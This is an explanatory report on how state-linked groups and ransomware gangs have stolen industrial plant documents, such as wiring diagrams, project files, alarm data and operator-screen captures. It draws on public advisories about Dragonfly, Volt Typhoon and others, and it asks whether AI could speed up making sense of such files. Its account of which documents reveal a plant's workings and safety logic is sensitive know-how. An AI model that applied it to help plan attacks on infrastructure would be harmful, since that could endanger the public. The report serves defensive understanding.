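# Theft of engineering documents and operator screens in industrial intrusions, and what AI could make of them

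## What engineering documents and operator screens tell an intruder

Engineering documents are the drawings, program files and written instructions that people use to build, run and repair an industrial plant. Intruders in the networks of energy, water and manufacturing companies have repeatedly copied them, along with pictures of the screens operators use to monitor the plant, often without any damage following. The thefts still matter because anyone who wants to make a pump or breaker malfunction in a particular way has to know how that plant works, and the documents contain much of that knowledge. A newer worry is that AI systems that read drawings and code might soon greatly reduce the skill and time needed to make sense of a large haul of stolen files.

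Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator stations and software that runs one industrial process. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is a type of ICS that supervises equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid.

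### From the sensor to the screen

The basic unit of such a system is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes its three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point), and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, changes the process to bring the measurement closer to the target.

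In a water tank that should stay three-quarters full, a sensor measures the level and sends it to a controller, often as an electric current between 4 milliamperes, which stands for 0 percent of the measuring range, and 20 milliamperes, which stands for 100 percent. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Several times a second, it reads its inputs, runs its stored program and updates its outputs, which might open a valve (Krotofil, *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, 2023). The program also contains interlocks, rules that block harmful combinations, such as running a pump with no flow.

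Operators monitor and control the process through the operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI). It shows a picture of the process with live values and lets them change set points, operate equipment manually and even override interlocks. Nearby there is usually an engineering workstation, which engineers use to program the controllers, and a historian, a database that stores measurements for the long term.

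### Why office networks hold so much of this material

Very little engineering work happens at the controller. Outside engineering firms write most control programs, according to Krotofil, and the source files are stored on the engineering workstation or on shared drives. The workstation also holds design documents and records of past changes. Plants copy some or all of their historian data into a buffer zone between the control and office networks, and business applications on the office network read it from there.

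*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, warned plant owners that their corporate networks hold a significant amount of information about the control system and the process. It added that an intruder may go to a supplier or partner instead, since a contractor can hold the same project files. Stealing the material takes no special skill in industrial systems. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) noted that the drawings are stored on ordinary computers that ordinary intrusion tools can reach, and that a basic graphics program can open them.

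The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, and two of its entries deal with the theft of specifications, schematics and layout diagrams. *Data from Information Repositories* covers databases, including those in the corporate network, and *Data from Local System* (2023) covers files on a single machine. An intruder can therefore steal much of a plant's documentation without entering the OT network, and a report of such a theft is not in itself evidence that the thief could reach a controller.

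### What each kind of document shows and leaves out

A **piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID)** shows the plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments, how they connect, and an identifier for each main component. Green and colleagues value it especially for mechanical equipment, which control programs often omit. Their example is the check valve, which physically stops water from flowing backwards whatever the software commands. The drawing doesn't show how the controller operates these parts, such as the level at which a pump starts or the conditions that stop it. Notation varies from site to site. Plants also change after they are designed, so an old P&ID may show equipment that has since been moved or removed. An as-built record, which matches the current plant, is much more useful, but a thief can't always tell from the file whether he has one.

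A wiring diagram lets the reader trace an instrument or a motor to a particular terminal on a particular controller. Together with the P&ID, it gives a baseline view of what the controller can sense and move, but not of the program in between. Related documents fill some of that gap. Input/output lists name the signals going in and out, and cause-and-effect diagrams show which condition triggers which action. Green and colleagues point out that one-line diagrams of the electrical system often contain information on safety interlocks.

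A **panel layout** shows where devices sit inside a control cabinet, usually with a parts list. It is the least related to the process of all these documents, since the cabinet at a pumping station can look much like the one at a bakery. But it does show the devices' makes and models, and MITRE lists the vendors a site uses among the things an intruder learns from stolen files.

A **project file** is the engineer's editable copy of a controller's program, and an intruder can learn much more from it than from the copy stored in the controller. Green and colleagues printed extracts of both from one Siemens controller. In the engineer's copy, the line of logic had a title and a description that linked a data point to a physical part, "Valve 2". The controller's copy had neither, and they judged logic in that state extremely difficult to analyze without other documents. They called this the worst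 case, because readable names can survive in the device if engineers have assigned them.

A well-commented project file is probably the most informative item on this list. It covers the core design of the process, the functions operators can run by hand, the safety and alert functions inside the controller, and the neighboring devices on the network. Mechanical safeguards and the reasons behind the design are mostly missing unless someone typed them in.

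The **operator-screen configuration file** holds the graphics, the functions available to the operator, the names behind each displayed value, and the scaling, which converts the controller's raw numbers into units such as liters or degrees. As with controllers, the version on the running machine is normally compiled, and recovering everything from it takes much more work.

A screen capture contains even less. It is easy to follow because operator screens are designed to show the state of the plant at a glance, and it shows which parts of the process operators can see and control. But it leaves out the control logic and usually doesn't show which location in the controller's memory each number corresponds to. A single capture also can't show what is normal, since a tank at 40 percent might be halfway through a routine fill.

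**Historian configuration.** The configuration maps readable names to data points, much as the operator screen's does, though Green and colleagues found it less detailed. The choice of what to record also hints at which measurements matter to managers. Months or years of stored readings show how the plant normally behaves, which no drawing does, though they don't explain why a value changed.

**Alarm list.** Alarms notify operators of abnormal conditions that call for action. Krotofil reproduces one scheme that ranks them by their consequences for money, health and safety, and the environment, and by the time left to respond, with under five minutes as the most urgent class. A list prioritized this way is in effect the owner's ranking of what could go wrong. But an alarm limit marks the point where a person should step in, which may be well short of the point where anything fails, and the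 list may omit the mechanical protection that would act between the two.

**Operating procedure.** Procedures are written instructions for staff, so a reader with little engineering training can learn from them the order of steps and the purpose of each. They may also describe routines outside the control system, such as periodic physical checks. They seldom link an instruction to a data point, and staff don't always follow them.

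Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker has no single source to consult. But the documents fill one another's gaps. A name missing from a bare control program may appear in the historian's configuration, and a safeguard missing from both may appear on the P&ID. Combining many such documents into one consistent account of how the plant works looks like the part of the attacker's job that AI is best suited to.

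### Tags, data points and process comprehension

Most of the difficulty in synthesis comes from names. A data point is a single source of data or a single controllable function in a control system, and each has a unique identifier that the system uses. A tag is the readable name that engineers give the point for operators' convenience.

Tags in a large plant can be hard to read. They often follow the site's own code, which includes details such as the plant area and the type of equipment, while the plain description is stored somewhere else. Krotofil gives the example "TMHS KQP536NR".

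Suppose a stolen screen capture shows the number 62.4 next to that tag. It could be a temperature, a pressure or the percentage that a valve is open. It could also come from what engineers call a soft point, a value that the software calculates and no instrument measures directly, rather than a hard point, which corresponds to a physical input or output. Even after the intruder works out that 62.4 is a tank level in percent, he still needs to know which tank it is, what feeds and drains it, which controller acts on the reading and what else in the plant responds. The number is of almost no use for causing a planned effect until he can trace the tag to a physical part.

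Intruders collect tags because tags give context to raw values and let them map inputs and outputs to the control process, as another ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *Point & Tag Identification* (2020), explains. Green and colleagues ranked working out how physical processes, points, tags and control functions relate among the most time-consuming tasks an attacker faces. They based that judgment on having done it themselves on a small test rig, and they did not estimate the hours it takes.

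They also coined the term "process comprehension" for what the work produces, which is an understanding of the physical and computational components and behavior that keep a particular plant running safely. Two water treatment works of the same type differ in scale, equipment, age and settings, so they argued that an attacker would have to build up this understanding again at each site.

All this gives a plant only limited protection. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption, and doesn't mind being noticed at once, needs to know far less. Some plants also run a standard data-exchange service, OPC, that supplies names and values together, which could spare an intruder inside the control network much of the work of matching them using documents. However, an intruder who understands the documents still may not know enough to cause a planned physical effect. Krotofil remarks that "breaking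 into a system is not the same as breaking a system", and her list of what an attacker must understand includes control theory, the physics of the process and the conditions under which equipment fails, only some of which is covered in a plant's own files.

### Where document theft fits in an attack

Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps that defenders can interrupt at any point. Analysts at Lockheed Martin, the US defense company, published a version for office networks in 2011. Assante and Lee adapted it to industrial systems in their ICS Cyber Kill Chain, mainly by splitting it into two stages.

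Stage 1 is espionage. The intruder researches the target, chooses a way in, gains access, sets up remote control of the foothold, and then moves around, finding and copying data. Document theft comes at the end of this stage and can happen entirely in an office network or at a supplier.

Stage 2, the attack on the process, begins away from the plant. The attacker first develops a capability for one specific installation. Assante and Lee expected this development to rely mostly on stolen data, because experimenting on the live plant would risk discovery. The attacker then validates the capability by testing it on similar or identically configured systems. For a serious effect, he may have to buy the physical equipment. He returns to deliver the attack only after this testing. A long quiet period can separate the two stages, and the victim has little chance of seeing what the attacker does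 during it.

The model only partly helps to interpret past thefts. Havex, malware used by a group that researchers call Dragonfly, gathered information from thousands of sites, and in 2015 Assante and Lee classed it as a successful Stage 1 operation with no documented Stage 2. When no attack follows a theft, the intruders might have shelved their plans for one, might still be preparing it, or might only have wanted to spy, which Assante and Lee thought was often worth more to an intruder than destruction. The stolen files look the same in all three cases, so they don't show which explanation is right.

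The model covers the step that matters most here in less detail. Green and colleagues criticized it for treating attack development and tuning as a single phase and for giving few details of how an attacker gets from reconnaissance to a working attack. That phase includes reading and combining documents as well as very different kinds of engineering work, and the model does not specify how much of the time each takes.

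How much AI would help an attacker with stolen plant documents therefore depends on two things. The first is how much it could speed up document synthesis when the files are real ones, with scanned drawings, missing comments, coded tags and records that no longer match the plant. The second is whether synthesis is the step that limits the whole attack. If attackers spend most of their time gaining access, obtaining equipment and testing, even instant synthesis would bring the attack forward only a little.

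## What Dragonfly took from energy companies, 2011 to 2018

Dragonfly, the group behind Havex, hacked energy companies in the United States and abroad from at least 2011 until 2018. Security researchers also call it Energetic Bear, Berserk Bear and Crouching Yeti. US prosecutors allege that it is a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), and in March 2022 they unsealed charges against three FSB officers.

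Nearly everything public about what Dragonfly took comes from the US government. The main account is US-CERT's *Russian Government Cyber Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018), an alert better known as TA18-074A. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrote it, and US-CERT, the DHS computer emergency team, published it on March 15, 2018. DHS added briefing slides that July. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the Department of Energy (DOE), covers the whole campaign, including Havex. These documents mostly agree, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because they come from overlapping groups of investigators and the advisory refers readers back to the alert.

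### Havex and its inventory of control systems

In the first phase, the group got into many networks through the companies that supplied their control software. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Pavel Aleksandrovich Akulov* (2021), describes one case. Prosecutors allege that an FSB officer and others broke into the website of a global maker of industrial automation products in August 2012, then returned in November and downloaded some of its driver software. In 2013 and 2014, customers who downloaded the company's drivers got copies with Havex hidden inside, and one copy turned up on a SCADA device at a US power plant.

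Once Havex was running on a computer, it searched the network for servers running the OPC data-exchange service. For each server, it recorded details such as name, vendor, software version and running status. It could also list the server's tags, with each tag's name, type, access setting and identifier.

An intruder with such a list knows which vendors' equipment a site uses and what its engineers call their data points. But the items CISA, FBI and DOE describe are the names and properties of tags, without their readings. Nothing in such a list ties a name to a particular pump or valve. If engineers name tags with a site code, most of the entries would be about as hard to read as Krotofil's "TMHS KQP536NR".

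Havex also gathered lists of files and installed programs, email address books, and settings for the virtual private networks (VPNs) that staff use to connect from outside. The file lists didn't include the files themselves, but the group could also use Havex to extract data and install more malware, so it could go back for anything that looked interesting.

Prosecutors count more than 17,000 infected devices in the United States and elsewhere, including controllers at power and energy companies. The count doesn't show how many plants were affected or how many of the devices could reach an OPC server.

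While collecting information, Havex intermittently crashed several common OPC programs, which could cut off any application that relied on them for data. Even if the group only wanted information, it might have disturbed a plant by accident.

The group spread Havex widely through suppliers, but it also chose targets by name. In July 2012, according to the Department of Justice, its members read a page on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website about companies and agencies in the US nuclear industry, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the operator of Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Kansas. The group later targeted both with fraudulent emails. In December 2012 it broke into the website of a consulting firm for nuclear power providers and took the usernames and passwords of more than 10,000 people, hundreds of whom worked at organizations it targeted during the campaign.

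### Reaching energy companies through their suppliers

The accounts differ on when the second phase began. CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (March 8, 2018) traces the activity back to May 2017 and doesn't name a government behind it. A week later, DHS and the FBI attributed it to Russia and moved the start back to March 2016. The indictment puts the start in early 2014, when the group allegedly broke into a server at a construction company in Michigan. Investigators were probably still finding older intrusions, and they may have missed others.

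To get into the energy companies it wanted, the group first broke into small companies that already dealt with them, which DHS and the FBI call "staging targets". These included equipment vendors, suppliers, research partners and integrators (firms that assemble control systems for plants). Emails from such firms look trustworthy to the energy company, and the firms may also hold copies of its project files. The government accounts describe the group exploiting that trust, but they don't report that it took a client's engineering documents from a supplier, although it would have been well placed to do so.

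NCCIC's *Russian Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* (2018), the slides from the July briefing by the DHS cybersecurity center, has a timeline showing how patient Dragonfly could be. The group broke into one vendor in early 2016 and didn't use that access for more than a year. In early 2017 it entered a second vendor's network and used it to send fraudulent emails to another vendor and a government body. It moved from vendor to vendor, and from one of them it sent emails to US utilities. Then it returned to the first vendor and used its network to enter several energy utilities and IT service providers.

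Many of the emails were written for control engineers. *U.S. ties Russia to energy-sector hacks* (Sobczak, 2018, E&E News) quotes one from "Jon Patrick", supposedly a controls engineer at the Michigan construction company, who attached his résumé. Opening the attachment could send the reader's login details to the group. Prosecutors say that such emails went to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organizations. The group also planted credential-stealing code on websites, about half of them trade publications and information sites on process control or critical infrastructure. It could use the stolen passwords to log in as a member of staff, because every victim had an internet-facing remote-access system that required only a password.

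The group obtained at least one useful picture without breaking in. While researching its targets, it downloaded a small photograph from a public human resources page. The file was a high-resolution image that, when enlarged, showed control equipment models and status information in the background. The photograph revealed some of the same information as a panel layout or screen capture. Neither alert identifies the company or explains how much of the status information was readable.

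### The four stages inside an energy company

The July 2018 slides divide the group's progress toward control systems into four stages.

The intruders first got into the corporate network with either stolen credentials or a remote-desktop connection that the company had already opened to the outside.

In the second stage, they copied documents about the control system from corporate servers. NCCIC listed vendor information, reference documents, the control system's architecture and layout diagrams. According to the alert, the intruders had first concentrated on finding and browsing file servers, and had run a script that collected the names of folders and files from computers across the network. Havex had also gathered lists of files, so in both phases the group could see what a company held before deciding what to take.

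In the third stage, the intruders tried to get closer to the controls by downloading remote-access profiles from a "jumpbox", an intermediate computer that staff log into on their way to more sensitive systems. The profiles were saved settings for connecting to particular machines, and they contained configuration information for reaching control systems. They did not describe how a plant works, but in the short run they might have been more useful to the group than any drawing, because they showed which machines led to the controls and how to connect to them.

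In the last stage, the intruders downloaded configuration data and screenshots from the operator screen. The "configuration data" could have been the screen's own configuration file, which would have given the group the names and scaling behind the displayed values and made the screenshots much easier to interpret. It could equally have been the machine's network settings.

The four stages are a composite of several intrusions, and most victims probably didn't go through all of them. At Wolf Creek, the best-known target, prosecutors describe only a breach of the business network, whose computers had no direct connection to control equipment. An official of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told Sobczak that there was "no digital pathway" into a nuclear plant. He declined to speculate about what the intruders may have stolen from nuclear companies' corporate networks, but said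 that companies keep the highest-risk security information isolated from administrative computers. Isolating that information matters as much here as isolating the controls, because isolating a controller doesn't protect a copy of its wiring diagram on an office server.

### Which documents the record names

Only two engineering files are publicly known by name. DHS and FBI listed "SCADA WIRING DIAGRAM.pdf" and "SCADA PANEL LAYOUTS.xlsx" as examples of what the intruders accessed on corporate networks. The rest of the record consists of categories, descriptions and fragments.

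| Material | Where the group got it | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| List of OPC servers and tags | Networks with Havex on them | A description of what the malware could collect |
| Wiring diagram and panel layouts | Corporate network | Two file names, given as examples |
| Vendor information, reference documents, control-system architecture, layout diagrams | Corporate servers | The names of the categories |
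| Data output from control systems | Corporate workstations and servers | A general description |
| Remote-access profiles | Jumpbox | The type of profile and its use |
| Pictures of an operator screen | Operator screen | Reconstructed fragments |
| Configuration data | Operator screen | Two words on a slide |
| Photograph with control equipment in the background | Public web page | A description |

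The alert, the July slides and the 2022 advisory do not mention piping and instrumentation diagrams. The indictment's summary of the group's methods is vaguer, referring only to "sensitive, private data". The group may still have taken such diagrams, since "reference documents" could easily include them, and so could "layout diagrams" if the investigators used the term loosely. But the theft is undocumented, so an estimate of what Dragonfly could have learned shouldn't assume it. The same goes for controller project files, alarm lists and operating procedures.

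The named files describe the control equipment more than the process. A file called "SCADA wiring diagram" might cover every instrument in the plant or only show how the SCADA cabinets connect to one another. The data output could have revealed more about the process, but the agencies didn't say how much there was or what it measured.

The group probably learned more about a process from the operator screen than from anything else on the list. DHS and the FBI published a reconstructed, heavily redacted screenshot. Several electricity experts who looked at it for Sobczak thought it could have come from an oil- or gas-fired cogeneration plant, which produces both electricity and useful heat. If they were right, the type of plant could be identified even with most of the details removed, and the intruders had the unredacted version.

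### How far the evidence goes

A file name doesn't show whether the wiring diagram was complete, whether it still matched the plant, or whether anyone on the Russian side opened it. There is also some doubt about which files were taken. In the alert, DHS and FBI wrote that the intruders "accessed" the engineering files but "copied" the remote-access profiles. The firmer statement that the group removed documents comes from the July slides and the 2022 advisory, which list categories instead of file names. Dragonfly's theft of layout diagrams and reference documents is therefore well supported, but it is somewhat less certain that the group took the two commonly cited files.

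The published list could also understate what was taken, because the intruders deleted evidence. At the suppliers, they created accounts to clear logs, and they removed software they had installed along with its records. At the energy companies, they deleted their screenshots, their tools and scripts, the text files those scripts had produced, and a record that Windows keeps of connections to other machines. Investigators still pieced together fragments of an operator screen, but nobody knows how many other pictures or documents were deleted without leaving a trace.

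Some of the screenshots may have been worthless, because the group ran a screen-capture program on a long list of computers across a victim's network and would have captured many email inboxes and spreadsheets. The security company Symantec had reported in September 2017 that the group was capturing images of control systems at US and European targets, and the program that DHS found matched the one in Symantec's report. This is the closest thing to outside corroboration in the record, although the government investigators had read Symantec's work before publishing their own.

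It is also less clear than early coverage suggested how deep the group got. Sobczak wrote in March 2018 that the hackers had stolen data "from deep within the control networks" of several generating facilities. According to the alert, that data was on machines in a corporate network, where control systems had sent it. Four years later, CISA, FBI and DOE were still writing that the stolen information came from corporate networks and "possibly" from operational technology. The July slides show the intruders downloading material from an operator screen, so the agencies' caution is hard to explain unless they were unsure where that screen was.

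The slides' count of "hundreds of victims (targeted or affected)" puts companies that only received an email in the same group as companies that lost drawings. In one case from 2017, a user at a South Dakota energy firm opened the malicious attachment and nothing happened, because the hackers hadn't activated the server it was meant to contact. Jonathan Homer, who led the industrial control systems group in the DHS incident response team, was more precise at a briefing on July 23. In E&E News' *Russian hacking attempts alarm election and energy watchers*, he said that "quite a few" of the hundreds of organizations were actually compromised, and that in at least one case the attackers reached the controls of a small generator. He said they "could turn the switches, but they didn't".

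That remark produced alarming headlines, and DHS soon qualified it. *DHS Warns that Russians Hacked Control Rooms*, in Power Magazine, reported a spokeswoman's statement that the hackers had accessed the control system of "a very small generation asset" whose loss would not have affected the larger grid. A week later, Sobczak (2018), in *Security*, reported that Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, thought the hackers had reached perhaps "one or two wind turbines". The published screenshot had been identified as showing a cogeneration plant, so either it came from a different site or one of the two identifications is wrong.

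Nobody has reported physical damage from the campaign. According to the July 2018 slides, the effect was "limited to access so far, with no physical impact identified". The Department of Justice's 2022 announcement of the charges, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, also describes no physical effect from Dragonfly, though it describes two emergency shutdowns at a refinery in a separate case that prosecutors unsealed the same day.

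If Homer was right about the switches, the group could have shut down that small generator without understanding any drawings. Anyone who has taken over an operator screen can control the equipment manually, as the operators do. Documents would have mattered for something more ambitious, such as damaging a machine in a way its protection wouldn't catch.

### What the thefts were for

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that keeps a public list of state-backed cyber operations, classes the campaign as espionage in *Targeting of U.S. energy and other critical infrastructure sectors* (2018). Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos and co-author of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, took a similar view of the July 2018 disclosures. He told Power Magazine that talk of throwing switches and causing blackouts was misleading and that the activity was "more akin to reconnaissance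 into sensitive networks". He also called it "incredibly concerning".

Prosecutors see the intrusions as preparation for sabotage. According to the indictment, the officers aimed to keep secret access to energy companies' systems, which would let the Russian government "disrupt and damage such systems, if it wished". The first count goes beyond that ability and accuses the officers of conspiring to damage an energy facility, among other offenses. Jon DiMaggio, an analyst at Symantec, had come to a similar conclusion in 2017. He wouldn't say whether the attackers could have brought down part of the grid, but he thought they were determined to acquire the ability.

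A grand jury returned the indictment in August 2021. The Department of Justice noted that an indictment is merely an allegation and that the law presumes the defendants innocent. Russia's deputy foreign minister had already called the US accusations "groundless" in March 2018.

Espionage and preparation for sabotage can overlap. *U.S. Blames Russia for Cyber Attacks on Energy Infrastructure*, by the law firm Hunton, quotes unnamed security experts and former US officials as saying that behavior like this is generally aimed at espionage, with the potential for sabotage if needed. The long-dormant foothold at the first vendor is consistent with either purpose.

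The stolen documents, including wiring diagrams, do little to settle whether the group intended sabotage. The case that it did rests mainly on the access it kept. Evidence that it had collected everything about one plant, including the controller programs and mechanical drawings, would have pointed more strongly to a planned attack. The public record instead shows that it took some general engineering files from an unknown number of companies and reached the controls at one small site. The government accounts also don't describe what the group did with the files, so it is unclear from this campaign whether reading them was the difficult part of using them.

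A third possibility is that Russia wanted the intrusions to be discovered, as a warning. None of the officials, prosecutors and analysts quoted above argues for this, and the deleted logs and screenshots count against it. But an intrusion can work as a warning even if nobody intended it to. In March 2018 James Clapper, a former US director of national intelligence, told Sobczak that he did not expect the United States to respond in kind unless it was confident it could withstand the retaliation. He worried, among other things, that the Russians had left malware in key targets "that they can activate at a time of their choosing".

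## Other thefts of plant documents, by states and by ransomware groups

At least six groups or campaigns, including Dragonfly, have taken technical information about industrial plants since 2007. Investigators suspect Chinese intruders in four of the other five cases and Iranian intruders in the fifth. Ransomware gangs have also published plant documents online, where almost anyone can download them.

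### Oil, gas and pipeline companies, 2007 to 2013

The security company McAfee named a series of intrusions into oil, energy and petrochemical companies Night Dragon. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, puts the likely start in 2007 and counts at least five multinational companies as targets, and possibly 12. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) dates the attacks from November 2009. The intruders took files about oil and gas field production systems, along with financial documents on exploration and bidding. In some cases they also collected data from SCADA systems. Neither account specifies this data, which could have been anything from tag names to production figures.

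The bidding documents suggest a commercial motive. A rival bidder would also like to know how much a field produces, so the theft of SCADA data doesn't show that anyone was planning sabotage. Idaho National Laboratory reports that no sabotage took place and treats the intended use of the data as unknown. McAfee claimed that the attackers were in China, but that doesn't mean they worked for the Chinese government. The attackers could have done more than steal, because, as Hemsley and Fisher point out, the same tools gave them complete control of the computers they had broken into and would have worked just as well on an operator screen.

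There is much better evidence about what the next group was looking for. Between December 2011 and 2013, intruders targeted 23 US natural gas pipeline operators. CISA's *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*, which the agency wrote with the FBI and published in July 2021, counts 13 confirmed compromises, 3 near misses and 7 cases in which investigators couldn't tell how far the intruders had got. (Elsewhere the advisory gives "at least 8" for the last group, but only 7 makes the total 23.)

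The intruders searched the companies' document stores for "SCAD*", which matches any term starting with those letters. They took system manuals, staff lists, usernames and passwords, and the phone numbers and logins for dial-up modems into the control systems. They also took information on the sites of remote terminal units, the small computers that relay readings and commands at outlying points on a pipeline. Most of this would help someone get into a control system rather than understand the pipeline. The manuals might have revealed more about the process, unless they were the vendors' standard product manuals.

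One victim set up a decoy system containing fake documents, some about SCADA and some about finance and other business matters. The company reported that the intruders copied the SCADA documents within 15 minutes and ignored the rest. This is one company's account of a single trial, but it is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that the thieves wanted control-system documents in particular.

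CISA and the FBI concluded that the intruders worked for the Chinese state. They judged from the content of the stolen data and the intruders' methods that the intruders were probably after access for future operations, not intellectual property. The agencies assessed that the ultimate aim was to help China develop the ability to damage pipelines or disrupt their operation. The intruders reached the SCADA networks of several companies and could have impersonated operators there. The agencies found no attempt to change how a pipeline ran, but in many cases there were no logs to examine.

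### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into US communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory written with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), reports that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies assess "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical operations, and they found its behavior inconsistent with ordinary espionage.

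The evidence that it stole plant documents is weaker. In one confirmed compromise, the group collected files from a file server, compressed them and "likely" copied them out of the network. The files included diagrams and documentation for SCADA systems, relays and switchgear. Relays detect faults in electrical equipment and signal breakers to open, and switchgear contains the breakers. Such documents could show how a site protects its electrical equipment, although the advisory doesn't specify whether these included the protection settings.

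The victim was probably a water organization, because the advisory describes a nine-month intrusion at one in which the group also collected files from a file server. During that intrusion, the group looked through saved connection settings that potentially gave it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another victim, it browsed folders containing construction drawings.

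The same advisory refers to industry reports that Volt Typhoon explores networks but does "not exfiltrate data", which the agencies say are consistent with their own observations. But the group does take some data, since the advisory describes it repeatedly copying password databases. It probably steals credentials routinely and documents only occasionally. It might also steal documents more often than anyone has noticed, since it selectively deletes logs. One probable theft is weak support for the agencies' broader statement that the group mainly collects information useful for causing physical effects, though they may have unpublished evidence.

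### Alarm data and engineering workstations

Robert Lee's company, Dragos, tracks an overlapping group under the name VOLTZITE. In announcing its annual report, Dragos (2026) reported that VOLTZITE had entered the operations of US midstream pipelines, which carry oil and gas from the fields. The group got in through cellular gateways, devices that connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network, and moved on to engineering workstations. There it manipulated the engineering software to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would shut the process down.

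That last detail is unusual. Most accounts of document theft end with the copying, but here the intruders were apparently trying to work out how a particular process behaves. They would need to know what shuts down a pipeline if they wanted to stop it, but also if they wanted to stay hidden and avoid stopping it by accident. Volt Typhoon has put a lot of effort into staying hidden.

Dragos responded by moving VOLTZITE into Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. Stage 2 includes preparing an attack, and Dragos evidently counts the study of shutdown conditions as preparation, so the move doesn't mean that the group attacked a pipeline.

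The group AZURITE also goes after engineering workstations. Dragos reports that it has taken network diagrams, alarm data and process information, and that its methods partly match those of Flax Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China. Its targets include manufacturers, defense and automotive companies, electric utilities, oil and gas companies and government bodies in the United States, Europe, Australia and the Asia-Pacific region. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds configuration files and describes the stolen operational intelligence as "only useful for disrupting operations". That is probably too strong, because a competitor could learn a lot from a car factory's process information, though it is harder to see what a competitor would do with alarm data.

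Dragos tracks 26 groups that threaten industrial systems, 11 of them active in 2025, but its two summaries describe only VOLTZITE and AZURITE taking plant documents. Another group, KAMACITE, scanned operator screens, motor drives, meters and gateways at US sites from March to July 2025. It could learn from these scans what equipment makes up a control loop, but not what the engineers had written about it. SYLVANITE breaks into networks and hands the access to VOLTZITE, so the group that ends up with a plant's documents may not be the one that broke in. Dragos saw SYLVANITE take login credentials from US electric and water utilities.

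Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Dragos names no victims in its summaries. Dragos also sells the kind of monitoring that such findings make attractive. But it observed SYLVANITE first-hand while responding to incidents, and its account of VOLTZITE fits what US agencies had published about Volt Typhoon two years earlier.

### Project files copied from controllers, 2026

In all these cases the intruders took documents from servers and workstations, but in 2026 a group took project files directly from controllers and then altered the programs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by seven US agencies, first appeared on April 7, and an update on July 22 added the theft of project files.

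Since at least March 2026, according to the advisory, the group has disrupted controllers at US water systems, energy organizations and government facilities, including local ones. The agencies assess that the group is affiliated with Iran and that it likely escalated because of Iran's recent hostilities with the United States and Israel. The controllers were made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other manufacturers, and the organizations using them had left them reachable from the internet. The intruders used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to the controllers and copied the project files to computers they controlled.

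They then modified or deleted parts of the programs and falsified the data on operator screens. Some changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no injuries or damaged equipment.

At one US victim, the group loaded an altered project file that kept the existing logic for equipment further down the line but added logic to override the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. By contrast, in a campaign that began in November 2023, the agencies saw CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromise at least 75 devices and replace the valid programs with its own. Attackers can erase a program without knowing what it does, but the group that altered the project file needed a copy of the program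 and some idea of which instructions mattered, because it kept most of the program and overrode only selected instructions.

This is the strongest public evidence, among the thefts described here, that stolen engineering files contributed to an attack. But it concerns one victim, and the advisory doesn't give the time between the copying and the change or explain how the attackers decided what to change. They may not have needed to understand much of the plant. If readable names had survived in the controller's copy of the program, as they sometimes do, they could have found the safety functions fairly easily.

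The group already had access to the controllers when it took the files, so the campaign also doesn't fit the usual picture of an intruder who steals documents, studies them for months and then returns. The agencies call its targeting opportunistic, and it seems to have picked victims because their controllers were exposed. More cases may emerge. Jones (2026) reported on August 20, in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, that Iran-linked groups were the suspects in a series of attacks on US water utilities.

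### Plant documents on ransomware leak sites

Governments that steal plant documents presumably keep them to themselves, but ransomware gangs often publish what they steal. A gang copies a company's files, usually before encrypting the originals, and threatens to post them on a leak site unless the company pays.

Mandiant, a security company that is now part of Google, tried to find out how often those leaks contain plant documents. Its researchers noted that there was little research on what such disclosures mean for industrial companies (reproduced in Dissent, 2022, *1 in 7 Ransomware Extortion Attacks Leak Critical Operational Technology Info*). Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk* gives the fullest account of their method.

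Mandiant's data showed more than 3,000 extortion leaks in 2021, about 1,300 of them from organizations in sectors that probably use OT, such as utilities and manufacturing. The researchers selected a couple of hundred of these by skimming the lists of files, the gangs' comments and the victims' lines of business. They discarded leaks they couldn't download or open. After an initial sorting, they examined about 70 by hand and found useful OT information in at least 10. The rest contained other business records, such as employee, financial and customer files.

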